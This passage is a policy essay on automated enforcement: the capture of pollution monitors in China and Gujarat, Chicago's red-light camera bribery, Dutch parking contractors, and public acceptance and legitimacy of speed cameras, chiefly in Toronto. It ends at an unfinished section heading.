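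Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent after automation. In a 2020 working paper, Greenstone, He and colleagues estimate the jump at about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with an average of 99.5 afterwards. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump. City leaders could have hidden some of the change by automating just as the air was getting cleaner for the season. In the 84 cities that automated at the central government's deadline, rather than on a date they chose, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms.

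The jump in reported PM10 was statistically significant in only 33 of the 74 cities with good enough data for separate estimates. Poorer and more polluted cities under-reported more, but the share of a city's officials convicted of corruption did not predict under-reporting. Reported sulphur dioxide hardly changed. The central government judged cities by an index that depended on PM10 more than 90 per cent of the time, so officials had little to gain from altering the other figures.

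Some officials kept tampering by hand. In Xi'an, they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes removed it when the readings became suspiciously low. Others cleaned the air around the stations, which required no access to the equipment.

### Contracts for the monitoring firms

In 2016 the central government took the stations from the cities and handed them to six private firms. Because it anticipated that cities might try to influence the firms, it chose them by tender, paid them itself and gave each one stations scattered across several provinces, with none in the firm's home city. But the cities could still buy other things from these firms, such as extra monitoring stations for their industrial zones.

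Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, compared each city's purchases from the firm running its stations with its purchases from the other five firms. Among pairs of cities and firms that did business at some point between 2015 and 2018, the chance of signing a contract in a given quarter was 12.5 per cent in 2015. After the reform, the chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the firm running the city's stations than for the other firms.

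After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported 3.3 to 5 per cent less pollution, but satellite readings did not change. The drop was, if anything, larger when Fisman and colleagues compared these cities with others that had signed contracts at the same time with one of the other five firms. This makes it unlikely that cities were buying equipment because they had begun a real clean-up.

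Reported pollution didn't rise before the signing, as it should have if the firms had instead extorted the contracts by threatening cities with bad readings. City leaders' careers are a better explanation. Contracts with the monitoring firm increased where the party secretary was 57 or younger when China's parliament met in 2018, and so still eligible for promotion, but there was no effect where the secretary was older.

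Nobody has shown exactly what made the readings fall. The contracts made less difference in rainy periods, which fits the suspicion that somebody was spraying water near the stations, since rain already cleans the air. A satellite average over a wide area could miss a small patch of clean air around one station.

Fisman and colleagues estimate that these deals undid roughly 65 to 130 per cent of the reform's gain in the cities that made them and had started with dirtier air. Satellite data show that fine-particle pollution in these cities fell by 0.56 micrograms per cubic metre less than in other cities that started with dirtier air but had no such deals. Fisman and colleagues divide this by 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms, Axbard and Deng's estimate of what the earlier real-time monitoring programme achieved. The comparison shows that the loss was large, but it doesn't measure the gain from the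 2016 outsourcing itself.

### Paying auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The factory used to choose the auditor and pay the bill. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit under this arrangement, although a full set of measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

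Independent engineers measured the same chimneys shortly after the auditors did. They found 59 per cent of plants over the legal limit for soot and dust, while the auditors had reported 7 per cent. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to satisfy the regulator but high enough to be believable.

Duflo and colleagues then ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator, covering 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

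Under the new terms, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Audit firms that worked in both halves of the experiment at once reported more honestly where the new terms applied. Their honesty therefore depended on how they were hired, checked and paid. Auditors still reported too many soot readings just under the limit, so some false reporting continued.

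The factories also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut back. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off water or electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once.

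The experiment can't show which change restored honest reporting, because every plant in the treated half got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change would have been weak alone. A factory could still bribe an auditor who was paid a flat fee. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors work, even if their readings were rechecked. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little would still skip measurements.

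Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect. When it began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations in the treated half, with no similar change in the other half. But the bonus started at the same time for everyone, so something else in the second year could have contributed.

Rechecking a fifth of the readings deters false reports only if auditors lose enough when caught. If a false report is worth 10,000 rupees to an auditor and the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, the auditor must stand to lose more than 50,000 rupees. Taking away the factory's power to rehire the auditor reduces what a false report is worth, and giving the auditor a well-paid position that dishonesty could end increases the potential loss.

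### Red-light cameras in Chicago

The money in Gujarat came from people who wanted fewer violations on record, while in Chicago it came from a company that wanted more cameras. John Bills, a city transport official, sat on the committee that recommended Redflex Traffic Systems for Chicago's red-light programme in 2003. He used his influence to expand the company's business until about 2011, according to *Former City of Chicago Transportation Official Sentenced to Ten Years for Corruption*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. Redflex paid for his golf trips and hotels. It also hired his friend, who received bonuses as the city added cameras. The friend testified that he often passed the money to Bills in envelopes during restaurant meals.

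Burton's *Red-Light Camera Company to Pay $20 Million Settlement to City of Chicago* puts the bribe at $2,000 for each of 384 cameras. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Redflex CEO Sentenced To 30 Months For Corruption* reports that Bills received ten years in prison and Karen Finley, Redflex's former chief executive, received 30 months. In Columbus, Ohio, by contrast, a lobbyist pleaded guilty to extorting campaign contributions from Redflex for local politicians, according to WOSU's *Chicagoan Sentenced In Redflex Camera Case* (2016).

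#### Paying by the ticket or by the camera

Chicago paid Redflex, which operated its red-light cameras, a flat monthly fee of between $3,250 and $5,000 per camera system, regardless of how many tickets it produced, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Red-Light Camera Program Review* (2014). People who distrust traffic cameras often suspect that the operator earns a share of each fine, but Redflex did not. The contracts brought the company $126 million over ten years. A flat fee gives a company no reason to forward doubtful photographs, but it does create a reason to install more cameras, and Redflex paid bonuses for installing them. An earlier audit could not confirm the city's claim that it had placed the cameras at junctions with many crashes.

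Under a contract that pays by the ticket, the company earns more whenever its staff give a doubtful photograph the benefit of the doubt. A deduction for each mistake can correct this. If the company earns *w* for a ticket that stands and loses *k* for one that someone later cancels, passing on a photograph with probability *q* of showing a real violation pays only if

*q* > *k* / (*w* + *k*).

If the company earns $30 for each success and loses nothing for a mistake, it profits from passing on any photograph with any chance of success. If it also loses $70 for each mistake, it profits only from photographs with more than a 70 per cent chance of success. But the deduction works only if somebody other than the company finds the mistakes, and many wrongly fined drivers never object.

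Chicago's contract with Redflex had a rule of this kind, requiring that at least 85 per cent of the cases the company passed on be good enough for a ticket. A second company, IBM, reviewed them all. The city could reduce its payments if Redflex fell short, but never did. Its contract with the next operator, Xerox, set the standard at 90 per cent, and in the first year the city deducted $28,867 for missed performance targets.

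A flat fee also doesn't remove the city's own financial interest in fines. From late 2003 to September 2014, Chicago issued 5 million tickets and took in over $520 million, about four times what it paid Redflex. At $100 a ticket, 44 tickets a month covered a camera's $4,395 monthly fee.

Even so, a desire for revenue does not explain the errors very well, because at least one of them cost the city money. In 2014 the Chicago Tribune reported sudden spikes in tickets at a dozen junctions, and the city found likely causes for three. At one junction, the camera's trigger speed dropped from 15 mph to as little as 5 mph for about seven weeks, producing 1,618 extra tickets. At another, a broken detector missed as many as 45,444 violations over four and a half years, worth $4.5 million in fines.

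The Inspector General found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the cameras to increase tickets, but could not rule it out because maintenance records were missing. City staff thought their job was to keep the cameras running, not to check their accuracy. Each month they looked at the ten busiest and ten quietest cameras, but they never compared one month with the next. This neglect would have made it hard to detect a contractor deliberately manipulating the cameras.

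#### A tenth of a second

After Xerox took over Chicago's red-light cameras from Redflex in February 2014, the city lowered the minimum yellow-light time for issuing a ticket from 3.0 to 2.9 seconds. Chicago is mistakenly known for shortening the yellow lights themselves to catch more drivers, as in the ABA Journal headline *Chicago generated 77,000 additional red-light tickets by shortening yellow-light times, report says*. Streetsblog Chicago's *Inspector General Issues a Reality Check on Trib's Red Light Cam Spin* (2014) points out that the extra tickets were legal, although some hearing officers threw them out.

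The change produced about 77,000 tickets, worth $7.7 million. DNAinfo's *IG Report Slams Red Light Camera Program for Poor Management* (2014) reports that the transport department defended it by citing an industry standard that allows signal timing to vary by a tenth of a second. Although that standard is a reason to expect some yellow lights of 2.9 seconds, it does not justify fining drivers who run the red lights that follow. The city had not announced the change, and it later agreed to return to three seconds.

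Anyone who can change one number in the software can create thousands of offences, and drivers cannot see that number. Nobody had to bribe an official or tamper with a camera in this case. Requiring the city to publish each change in advance, with the reason for it, would have taken little work.

### Dutch parking contractors and the revenue cap

Under Dutch law, a municipality's total income from parking fines may not exceed the total cost of enforcement, and a national maximum applies to each fine. On paper, then, a municipality can't profit from parking fines, however many scan cars it uses.

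The cap limits the city's profit from fines more effectively than the contractor's, because the contractor's fees count as part of the cost. Suppose a city collects €8 million in fines and spends €6 million on enforcement. It is €2 million over the cap and ought to charge less. If it instead buys €2 million of extra patrols from its contractor, it complies with the cap and the contractor earns more, but drivers still pay €8 million, or perhaps more because of the extra patrols.

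Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the six surveyed municipalities that outsource objections had also outsourced parking checks, fine collection and computer systems. A company that both issues fines and decides objections can influence how many of its own mistakes are found, which weakens any deduction for mistakes in a contract that pays by the ticket.

The authority warns that municipalities partly lose control of important safeguards when they hand over so much of the process. It recommends writing audits and evaluations into the contract from the start. Separating the jobs would be simpler. A city could still outsource the scan cars but handle objections itself, or give them to a company that issues no fines. It would have to manage another contract or hire staff, but the people deciding objections would no longer work for the company that issued the fines.

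### Choosing whom to pursue

Automated detection also gives power to whoever decides which violations to punish. Suppose 2,000 workshops in a city break a noise limit. Inspectors could once visit only 100 a year, and to harass a particular owner they had to catch that owner making noise. Sensors now record all 2,000 violations, but the city still issues only 100 fines. The mayor's office can search the list for owners who support a rival and direct the fines at them.

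All those fines would be correct, so the false positive rate and the false discovery rate would both be zero, and an owner who appealed would lose. The abuse would show only when the fined workshops were compared with those that escaped. If the rival's supporters own 5 per cent of the noisy workshops, random selection would give them about five of the 100 fines, and 40 could not plausibly be due to chance. An outsider needs the records of the 1,900 unpunished violations to make that comparison.

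Officials have the most power to choose whom to punish when a machine flags far more cases than they pursue. If every recorded violation automatically led to a fine, nobody could single out a mayor's opponents from among the violators, although someone could still choose where to put the sensors. Human review protects people against the machine's mistakes, but it also lets officials choose which cases to pursue.

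Chinese pollution penalties are a documented case of selective enforcement, though the case involves favoured firms rather than political opponents. Fisman and colleagues examined 9,543 air pollution penalties from 2016 to 2018. They compared industrial firms within 15 kilometres of a monitoring station with firms 30 to 45 kilometres away, before and after the city gave a contract to the company running its stations.

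After the contract, the chance that a distant firm received a penalty in a given quarter rose by 1.8 percentage points, from an average of about 2.9 per cent. The change for nearby firms was 2.2 points lower, implying a slight fall. So the gap opened mainly because officials penalised distant firms more often, even though nearby firms had nearly twice the assets and emitted about 1.5 times as much nitrogen oxides. Penalties for water pollution and noise showed no such shift.

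This is probably because city leaders had to show both economic growth and clean air. Once the stations reported cleaner air anyway, the leaders had less reason to trouble the large firms nearby. The rise for distant firms is only weakly statistically significant, so the evidence for unequal treatment is stronger than the evidence for a deliberate campaign against small firms.

Those in power can also protect their friends by leaving violations unpunished. Staff cuts like those among Brazil's forest inspectors have the same effect on enforcement as a captured inspector, even if the cuts have no corrupt motive.

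### How well the safeguards work

| Safeguard | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readings go straight to a higher authority | Before-and-after comparison at 654 Chinese stations | Reported PM10 rose by 35% |
| Auditors drawn by lot, paid centrally, rechecked and rewarded for accuracy | Randomised experiment with 473 Indian plants | False reports of compliance fell by about 80% |
| Monitoring firms chosen and paid by the central government | Comparison of city contracts and readings in China | Cities rewarded the firms in other ways |
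| Flat fee per camera | One case, Chicago | No reward for extra tickets, but bribes for extra cameras |
| Fine revenue limited to costs | Dutch law, effect unmeasured | Unknown |

The evidence is strongest for the Gujarat package because plants were randomly assigned to receive it. The flat fee alone was nearly double the usual price of an audit, and rechecking added to the cost. However, the cheaper audits had given the regulator very little useful information, so part of the earlier saving was not a real one.

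Under China's outsourcing, as under the Gujarat reform, the polluting side no longer chose or paid the monitor. The outsourcing failed where cities could offer the monitor other business. Fisman and colleagues suggest restricting such contracts, but add that this might discourage firms from bidding for the monitoring work. Restricting a firm's other contracts only in the cities where it runs the stations would let it sell everywhere else. Nobody has tried this, so its effect on bids is unknown.

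In both countries, a second measurement that the regulated parties did not control exposed the false readings. It came from engineers with no client to please in India and from satellites in China. For parking fines or red-light tickets, the equivalent would be a random audit by someone with no financial stake in the result. Such an audit tests whether the penalties issued are correct, so it would miss a mayor who enforces the rules only against opponents.

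To prevent favouritism, an agency with more flagged cases than staff could choose which to pursue by lot. If some violations are much more serious than others, it could first rank them by a published rule, then draw lots within each rank. Officials could no longer act on a hunch that an offender is dangerous, and they might still find ways to manipulate the ranking. Publishing the number of flags and penalties for each district and type of owner would let outsiders check for favouritism without naming anyone.

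Someone has to impose all of these measures. The Gujarat regulator helped run the experiment, and China's central government wanted accurate readings from the cities. A government that has captured its own enforcer has no superior to do this. In Chicago, the city's inspector general, federal investigators and a newspaper helped uncover what went wrong, and none of them answered to the department that ran the cameras. Route Fifty's *Red-Light Camera Company Finalizes Legal Settlement With Chicago* (2017) reports that Redflex agreed to pay the city $20 million. But the bribery had gone on for about eight years, and Bills had retired before the mayor referred the allegations for investigation in October 2012.

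## Public acceptance

Bribery gives people a reason to distrust an enforcer. In Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases if Used as a Tool*, Ralph, a planning researcher, says that fraud and kickbacks in cities such as Chicago and Anchorage spoiled the introduction of traffic cameras in the United States. But people also turn against honestly run programmes and tolerate some that make many mistakes.

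### Fair procedure and compliance

The best-known theory of why people accept enforcement comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler. He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who considered the authorities legitimate reported breaking fewer laws. Residents' views of legitimacy depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted. Tyler considers treatment fair when people have a say, decisions are neutral, and officials show respect and have motives that people can trust.

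A speed camera does well on neutrality, since it photographs the mayor's car like any other. But it gives drivers no chance to explain themselves, and they may think the government uses it to raise money rather than to make roads safer.

Later research supports the correlation better than the causal claim. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the evidence in 2017 and concluded that nobody had shown that fairer procedures make people more law-abiding. The correlation may arise because law-abiding people have more pleasant encounters with the police. In a Queensland trial, officers at randomly chosen breath-testing stops followed a courteous script, and drivers thought better of them. When Scottish police tried something similar, drivers were less satisfied than those stopped in the usual way. A 2022 trial in three American cities trained some officers in fair procedure. Crime fell by 14 per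 cent in the areas they patrolled, relative to comparison areas, but residents' belief in police legitimacy did not change significantly. If the training reduced crime, it probably did not do so by strengthening that belief, as Tyler's account would predict.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

Whether people prefer a machine depends partly on whom it would replace. In *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, Miller and Keiser (2021) showed 394 people an invented news story about a town choosing between a police officer and a camera for a troublesome junction. The story came with a photograph of two Black officers for half of the participants and two white officers for the rest.

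Université Laval's summary *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée* reports that 59 per cent of Black respondents shown a photograph of white officers preferred the camera, compared with 43 per cent of those shown Black officers. On a measure that combined fairness and preference, the figures were 69 and 45 per cent. The photograph made no significant difference to white respondents. Only 116 participants were Black, so the gap on each measure has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Fear of being searched may explain part of the effect, since 36 per cent of Black respondents shown white officers were concerned about this, compared with 16 per cent of those shown Black officers.

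In *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition to automated traffic enforcement?*, Ralph and colleagues tested whether governments could win support for cameras by arguing that they reduce racial bias in traffic stops. They presented this argument to some members of a representative American sample, which included 1,500 people according to Streetsblog NYC's *Support for camera enforcement increases when put in racial justice context* (2022). The message multiplied the odds of supporting cameras by 1.88, which would raise support from 50 to 65 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.11 to 3.18, which would put support between 53 and 76 per cent.

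A different message told people that cameras were there for safety and that politicians could not use them to raise revenue. People who read it were two and a half times more likely to support cameras, according to Streetsblog's *Four ways to build a better automated enforcement program*. That is probably also a ratio of odds, in which case support would rise from 50 to about 71 per cent. Either way, suspicion about money seems to reduce support, and a few sentences can weaken that suspicion, though perhaps only until people get their next ticket.

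People are more wary of AI judges than of traffic cameras. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than the same proceedings before a human. A hearing and a decision whose reasons people could follow narrowed this gap, and in some circumstances people rated the AI's procedure as no less fair than a human's. This suggests that people value human judges partly for the hearing and the reasons they provide, and an automated system could provide both.

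In *Governing Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin asked participants to rate short descriptions of public decisions made by people or algorithms, varying the stakes and the oversight. Participants saw automated decisions as less legitimate when the stakes were higher. They saw an algorithm as more legitimate when a human oversaw it, even if it was likely to make significant errors.

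*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) described sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions to 7,651 participants. The decisions were made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who saw an algorithm's recommendation and had the final word. The mixed procedure removed at least part of the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions.

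Agencies could easily misuse these findings. A reviewer who spends two seconds on each photograph may reassure the public as much as one who checks the facts, so a government that wants acceptance has little reason to pay for careful review. The participants were also judging other people's cases and had no fines to pay themselves.

### Toronto's school-zone cameras

An automated traffic camera programme in Ontario, Canada, changed drivers' behaviour but lost its legal basis after less than six years. Toronto started in January 2020 with 50 mobile cameras, nearly all beside schools. The city put up warning signs 90 days before fines began at each site and moved the cameras every three to six months. An officer reviewed the images before laying a charge.

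Researchers at the city's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) measured the results in *Automated Speed Enforcement Program Evaluation* (2023). The share of drivers who were speeding fell from 51.7 to 29.2 per cent on roads with a 40 km/h limit, and from 59.8 to 43.3 per cent in 30 km/h zones. After adjusting for differences between roads, the researchers put the overall reduction at 45 per cent. Speeding did not fall at 36 of the 204 locations, but comparisons with sites without cameras suggest that the cameras caused the general decline.

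The effect faded after the cameras were moved. The 2023 evaluation found that part of the reduction persisted at 39 sites four to six weeks later, but *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones*, SickKids' summary of a later journal article, reports that speeding returned to its earlier level. It also reports that 88 per cent fewer drivers exceeded the limit by at least 20 km/h while the cameras were there, so the cameras had the most effect on the most dangerous drivers.

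More than half of the drivers at these sites were speeding before the cameras were installed. Global News reported that only 16 per cent of drivers at Ottawa's pilot sites kept to the limit before the cameras, and 87 per cent did after four years with them. Victoria's phone and seatbelt cameras catch fewer than one driver in a hundred. A speed camera on an ordinary city street can therefore antagonise far more people than a phone or seatbelt camera, even if every ticket is correct.

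### Vandalism and the "cash grab" argument

A speed camera on Parkside Drive in Toronto issued more than 70,000 tickets worth C$7.5 million. Vandals cut it down several times, according to *Toronto streets 'significantly' more dangerous one year after speed camera ban* (Choghri, 2026). In September 2025, when the city had 150 cameras, vandals took down 16 of them, according to *Most Toronto, GTA residents want more speed cameras* (Burman, 2026).

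Some complaints to Toronto's city council concerned notices and appeals more than speed. Drivers could collect several fines from one camera before the first notice arrived by post, and in June 2025 the council asked staff whether it could limit them. The City of Toronto's *Review of Automated Speed Enforcement (ASE) Ticket Appeals Process* contains a request for an inquiry into the appeals system. Residents had reported that the website did not recognise their ticket numbers and that the telephone line dropped calls after two hours on hold. Another motion contained a complaint that the city's enforcement was not transparent and a request for a clearer speed threshold. These are failures of notice and voice, which Tyler's theory predicts will reduce support for an enforcer however accurate its radar is.

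Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, called the cameras a "cash grab" and dismissed the evidence that they worked as "hogwash". The first charge had some merit. Fines paid for Toronto's school crossing guards, at C$31.2 million, and for 18 traffic police officers, at C$3.9 million, which gave the city a reason to want the fines to continue. But Toronto also announced each camera three months ahead and moved it after a few months, which a city interested only in money would be unlikely to do.

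Angus Reid Institute's *Need for speed?* (2025) cites a Global News investigation which found that cameras had caught vehicles registered to members of Ford's cabinet more than 20 times in three years. Ministers therefore had a personal interest in the cameras, though this doesn't show why the government acted. Legislators who drive can be fined through automated enforcement, and they have the power to end it.

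Twenty-two mayors and municipal officials wrote to the Ontario government in October 2025 to defend speed cameras, according to The Pointer's *Feeling the need for speed* (2026). The province banned the cameras from 14 November and offered municipalities C$210 million for speed bumps and similar measures. CP24's *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent* (2026) reports the transport minister's argument that a bump slows drivers every time. A speed bump needs no photograph, fine or appeal, and nobody can call it a source of revenue. Toronto's mayor, Olivia Chow, replied that bumps are impossible on main roads because fire engines and ambulances use those roads.

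### What the polls showed

The government did not have majority support for the ban. Before the ban, a July 2025 survey of drivers cited in York Region's *Data shows Automated Speed Enforcement making a difference on Regional roads* found broad support for cameras near schools. Pollsters asked about the ban two weeks after it took effect, and about new cameras a year later.

| Date | People asked | Question | Answer |
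|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ontario drivers | Cameras in targeted areas, such as school zones | 73% in favour |
| November–December 2025 | 853 Ontario adults | Banning the cameras | 49% wrong move, 38% right move |
| November 2026 | Toronto residents | More speed cameras | 68% agree |
| November 2026 | Wider Toronto area | More speed cameras | 62% agree |

The questions differ too much for the answers to show a trend. Approving of a camera outside a school is easier than saying that an elected government was wrong. Some people who liked the cameras might also have been content with speed bumps instead.

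Support for the ban varied more by party than by where people lived. Among people who had voted for Ford's Progressive Conservatives, 60 per cent supported the ban and 28 per cent opposed it. More than two thirds of those who voted for the two main rival parties thought it was wrong. In central Toronto, 58 per cent opposed the ban and 24 per cent supported it, while the surrounding suburbs were almost evenly divided. Men aged 55 and over were the only group by age and sex in which a majority supported the ban.

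### After the cameras went dark

City staff measured speeds again at 104 former camera sites. According to the City of Toronto's *Safety Impacts of Cancellation of the ASE Program* (2026), the share of drivers exceeding the limit by at least 11 km/h rose from 2.0 to 8.1 per cent. The share speeding at all, summed across the speed bands, rose from about 20 to 44 per cent. Chow wrongly described this as a "four hundred per cent increase in speeds". The share of drivers at least 16 km/h over the limit rose by 380 per cent, from 0.6 to 2.9 per cent, while the speed that 85 per cent of drivers stay within rose by 4.8 km/h.

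The figures for deaths are much weaker evidence. Toronto had 25 fatal collisions from December 2025 to May 2026. CP24 compared this period with the three previous winters, which all had fewer deaths, but the city's report also includes the winter before those, when cameras were working and there were also 25 fatal collisions. The four winters with cameras averaged just under 20. With that average, chance alone would produce 25 or more about one time in seven. Only two of the 25 recent collisions happened within 100 metres of a former camera site. Higher speeds very probably do cause more deaths, but six months is too short to measure the increase.

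### Britain and France

British speed cameras have kept their support for much longer. In surveys for the government's evaluations in the early 2000s, about four in five people supported cameras as a way to reduce casualties. Local partnerships could then keep only enough of the fine revenue to cover their costs, cameras had to be visible, and sites normally needed a record of serious crashes. Newspapers still accused the authorities of greed, but the programme survived. When the motorway fault came to light in 2025, ministers withdrew the faulty cameras but did not ban speed cameras.

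France had also used speed cameras for years when, in July 2018, the government lowered the limit on most two-lane rural roads from 90 to 80 km/h. Polls showed large majorities against the change. That winter the "yellow vest" protests began, mainly over fuel taxes, and in January 2019 the interior minister said that about 60 per cent of the country's fixed cameras had been damaged or put out of action. The cameras were no less accurate than before, but they were now enforcing an unpopular limit. Parliament later allowed local authorities to restore the old limit on some roads.

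### Error, revenue, penalties and consent

Wrong tickets explain little of the public opposition to automated enforcement. Ontario's politicians argued about money and speed bumps, and hardly at all about faulty readings. People may forgive errors in a programme whose purpose they support. *Virginia's New AI Traffic Cameras Are Already Frustrating Local Residents* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a driver who had to write to a camera company before it withdrew three of her citations, and who still thought the system was needed. She is only one driver, and small fines are easier to forgive than debts of thousands of dollars like those of Robodebt.

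Suspicion about revenue better explains opposition to the cameras. It was Ford's main argument, and the American experiment suggests that removing the suspicion raises support. But it is seldom decisive for an individual. In the November 2026 poll, almost half of Toronto's residents agreed that the cameras were a cash grab, while 68 per cent wanted more of them, so at least about one resident in seven held both views.

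The size of the fine cannot be the main cause of opposition. Queensland has kept its cameras while charging A$1,209 for holding a phone, about ten times the average ticket on Parkside Drive. Support for cameras in Toronto and its surroundings was also higher among poorer households, for whom a fixed fine is heaviest. There, 75 per cent of households earning C$50,000 or less wanted more cameras, compared with 60 per cent of those earning C$100,000 or more. Poorer people may drive less and walk more, and so get more of the protection and fewer of the tickets. But several fines arriving together turn a modest penalty into a large one and make the system look like a trap.

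Lack of consent fits France best as an explanation for opposition to the cameras. It needs qualification in Ontario, because Toronto's elected council had approved each expansion of the programme and most residents wanted it. Many drivers, however, had not accepted the speed limit. They had ignored it for years with almost no risk of a penalty, and the cameras began enforcing it without anyone asking them whether 30 or 40 km/h was right for the road. The revenue from the cameras then gave them a respectable reason to object. The explanation also fits Britain, where drivers could check a site's crash record to see why it had a camera. However, it rests on three countries that differed in many other ways.

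An enforcement programme also needs the consent of those who can abolish it. In Toronto, 32 per cent of residents agreed strongly that there should be more cameras, while 36 per cent agreed only "somewhat". Opponents included a few people who cut down cameras with power saws and a provincial government whose own voters favoured a ban by two to one. A small group that bears the penalties will usually campaign harder than a large group that gains a little safety. Brazil's landowners have also pressed hard for limits on satellite-based embargoes.

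### Support without compliance

Drivers often support rules they break. In the July 2025 survey, 73 per cent of Ontario drivers approved of cameras in places such as school zones, and 40 per cent admitted to speeding in the past year. While 73 per cent said they slowed down near a camera, only 52 per cent said they were unlikely to speed up again after passing it.

People who support speed cameras may still speed and resent the ticket without being hypocrites. A parent may want every car near the school to go slowly but gain nothing by being the only driver who does, with impatient drivers queuing behind. A camera solves that problem by slowing everyone at once, so the parent can sincerely vote for it even if they speed on the next street.

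Two thirds of Toronto's residents wanted the speed cameras, and signs explained why they were there, but within months of the ban the share of drivers speeding at the old sites had doubled. This is at odds with the hope, based on Tyler's theory, that people who accept an enforcer will obey the law when nobody is watching.

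## Whether an accurate machine may rightfully punish

Some philosophers and lawyers would object to letting a city's cameras punish people even if the cameras made almost no mistakes and nearly all residents supported them. For some of these critics, the accuracy would make matters worse. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024), an article on digital searches such as DNA matching and facial recognition, argues that these searches endanger society because they detect crime too well.

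### Authority from results

The simplest defence of the cameras is that whoever enforces the law best should enforce it. The philosopher Richard Arneson holds that even democracy is legitimate only if it produces better results than the alternatives. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgement would. A driver already has a reason not to endanger children. If she drives more safely by obeying an enforced limit than by choosing her own speed, the authority that sets the limit has a claim on her obedience.

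Suppose the police and a machine would each impose 10,000 fines, and that 100 of the police fines but only one of the machine's would be wrong. A city that keeps the police because it prefers human authority would punish 99 more innocent people, and it would be hard to justify that preference to them.

Stone and Mittelstadt reply that being good at a decision doesn't entitle anyone to make it for others. Even if you could manage a spendthrift friend's money far better than she does, you may not take over her bank account. Defenders of the cameras can answer that the friend mainly harms herself, whereas a speeding driver endangers others. Raz also made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

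More seriously, accuracy can't settle who should do the enforcing. If accuracy were enough, a company that built a camera with half the state's error rate would seem to acquire the right to fine drivers, and to lose it when a rival released better software. Somebody also has to choose the speed limit and the size of the fine before anyone can count errors, so a camera network that perfectly enforces a foolish limit has an error rate of zero.

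Stone and Mittelstadt allow that good results can justify using a power that nobody was entitled to hold. For example, the apartheid government of South Africa had no right to rule, but it was still better for its police to enforce the law against murder. This exception covers emergencies and grave crimes, but it is much less plausible for parking fines, where little is lost by waiting for someone with proper authority.

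### Authority from the people policed

On the rival view, the power to punish must come from the people subject to it. Stone and Mittelstadt think individual consent, the most obvious source of that power, fails for most important automated decisions. Drivers can't avoid cameras without giving up driving, and few understand the software well enough to agree to it. Poorer people usually have the fewest alternatives, so their consent would be the least free.

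John Rawls proposed that governments justify their basic powers by reasons that no reasonable citizen would reject. Such reasons can support a right to a fair trial, but they are too general to settle how many wrongful fines a city should accept to catch one more offender. Stone and Mittelstadt therefore put most hope in democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over who holds a power and what its limits are. Citizens would not have to choose the software, just as legislatures license insurers and forbid them to discriminate without setting anyone's premium.

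Existing laws may not authorise everyone who gains power when a government automates. Stone and Mittelstadt cite COMPAS, a risk-scoring program used in American decisions about detaining defendants before trial. Its developer, Northpointe, gained influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state. Similarly, a statute that lets the police fine drivers doesn't obviously let a camera contractor choose how doubtful a photograph may be and still lead to a fine.

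Anthropic, a private company, trains its Claude models on a written "constitution" whose contents it chose. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes that citizens instead draft a constitution through hearings and assemblies, and that developers use it to train every frontier model operating in the jurisdiction. Abiri accepts, however, that a model's published principles don't show why it decided a particular case as it did.

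Voting offers little protection to an outvoted minority, because a majority could authorise a perfectly accurate machine to enforce a rule that burdens only that minority. Stone and Mittelstadt concede that equal influence does not guarantee any particular outcome. American courts have had a partial remedy since 1938, when a footnote in a Supreme Court case called for closer scrutiny of laws aimed at "discrete and insular minorities". Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for similar scrutiny of AI systems, partly because their training data often represent minorities badly.

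It can also be unclear which vote counts. Toronto's elected council approved its speed cameras, but Ontario's elected government banned them. Some citizens also have more influence than others because they have more money and time for politics. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that legitimacy comes in degrees, so a flawed democratic process can still confer some. This is reasonable, but it means authorisation will rarely show that a system is simply legitimate or illegitimate.

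### Mercy and room to disobey

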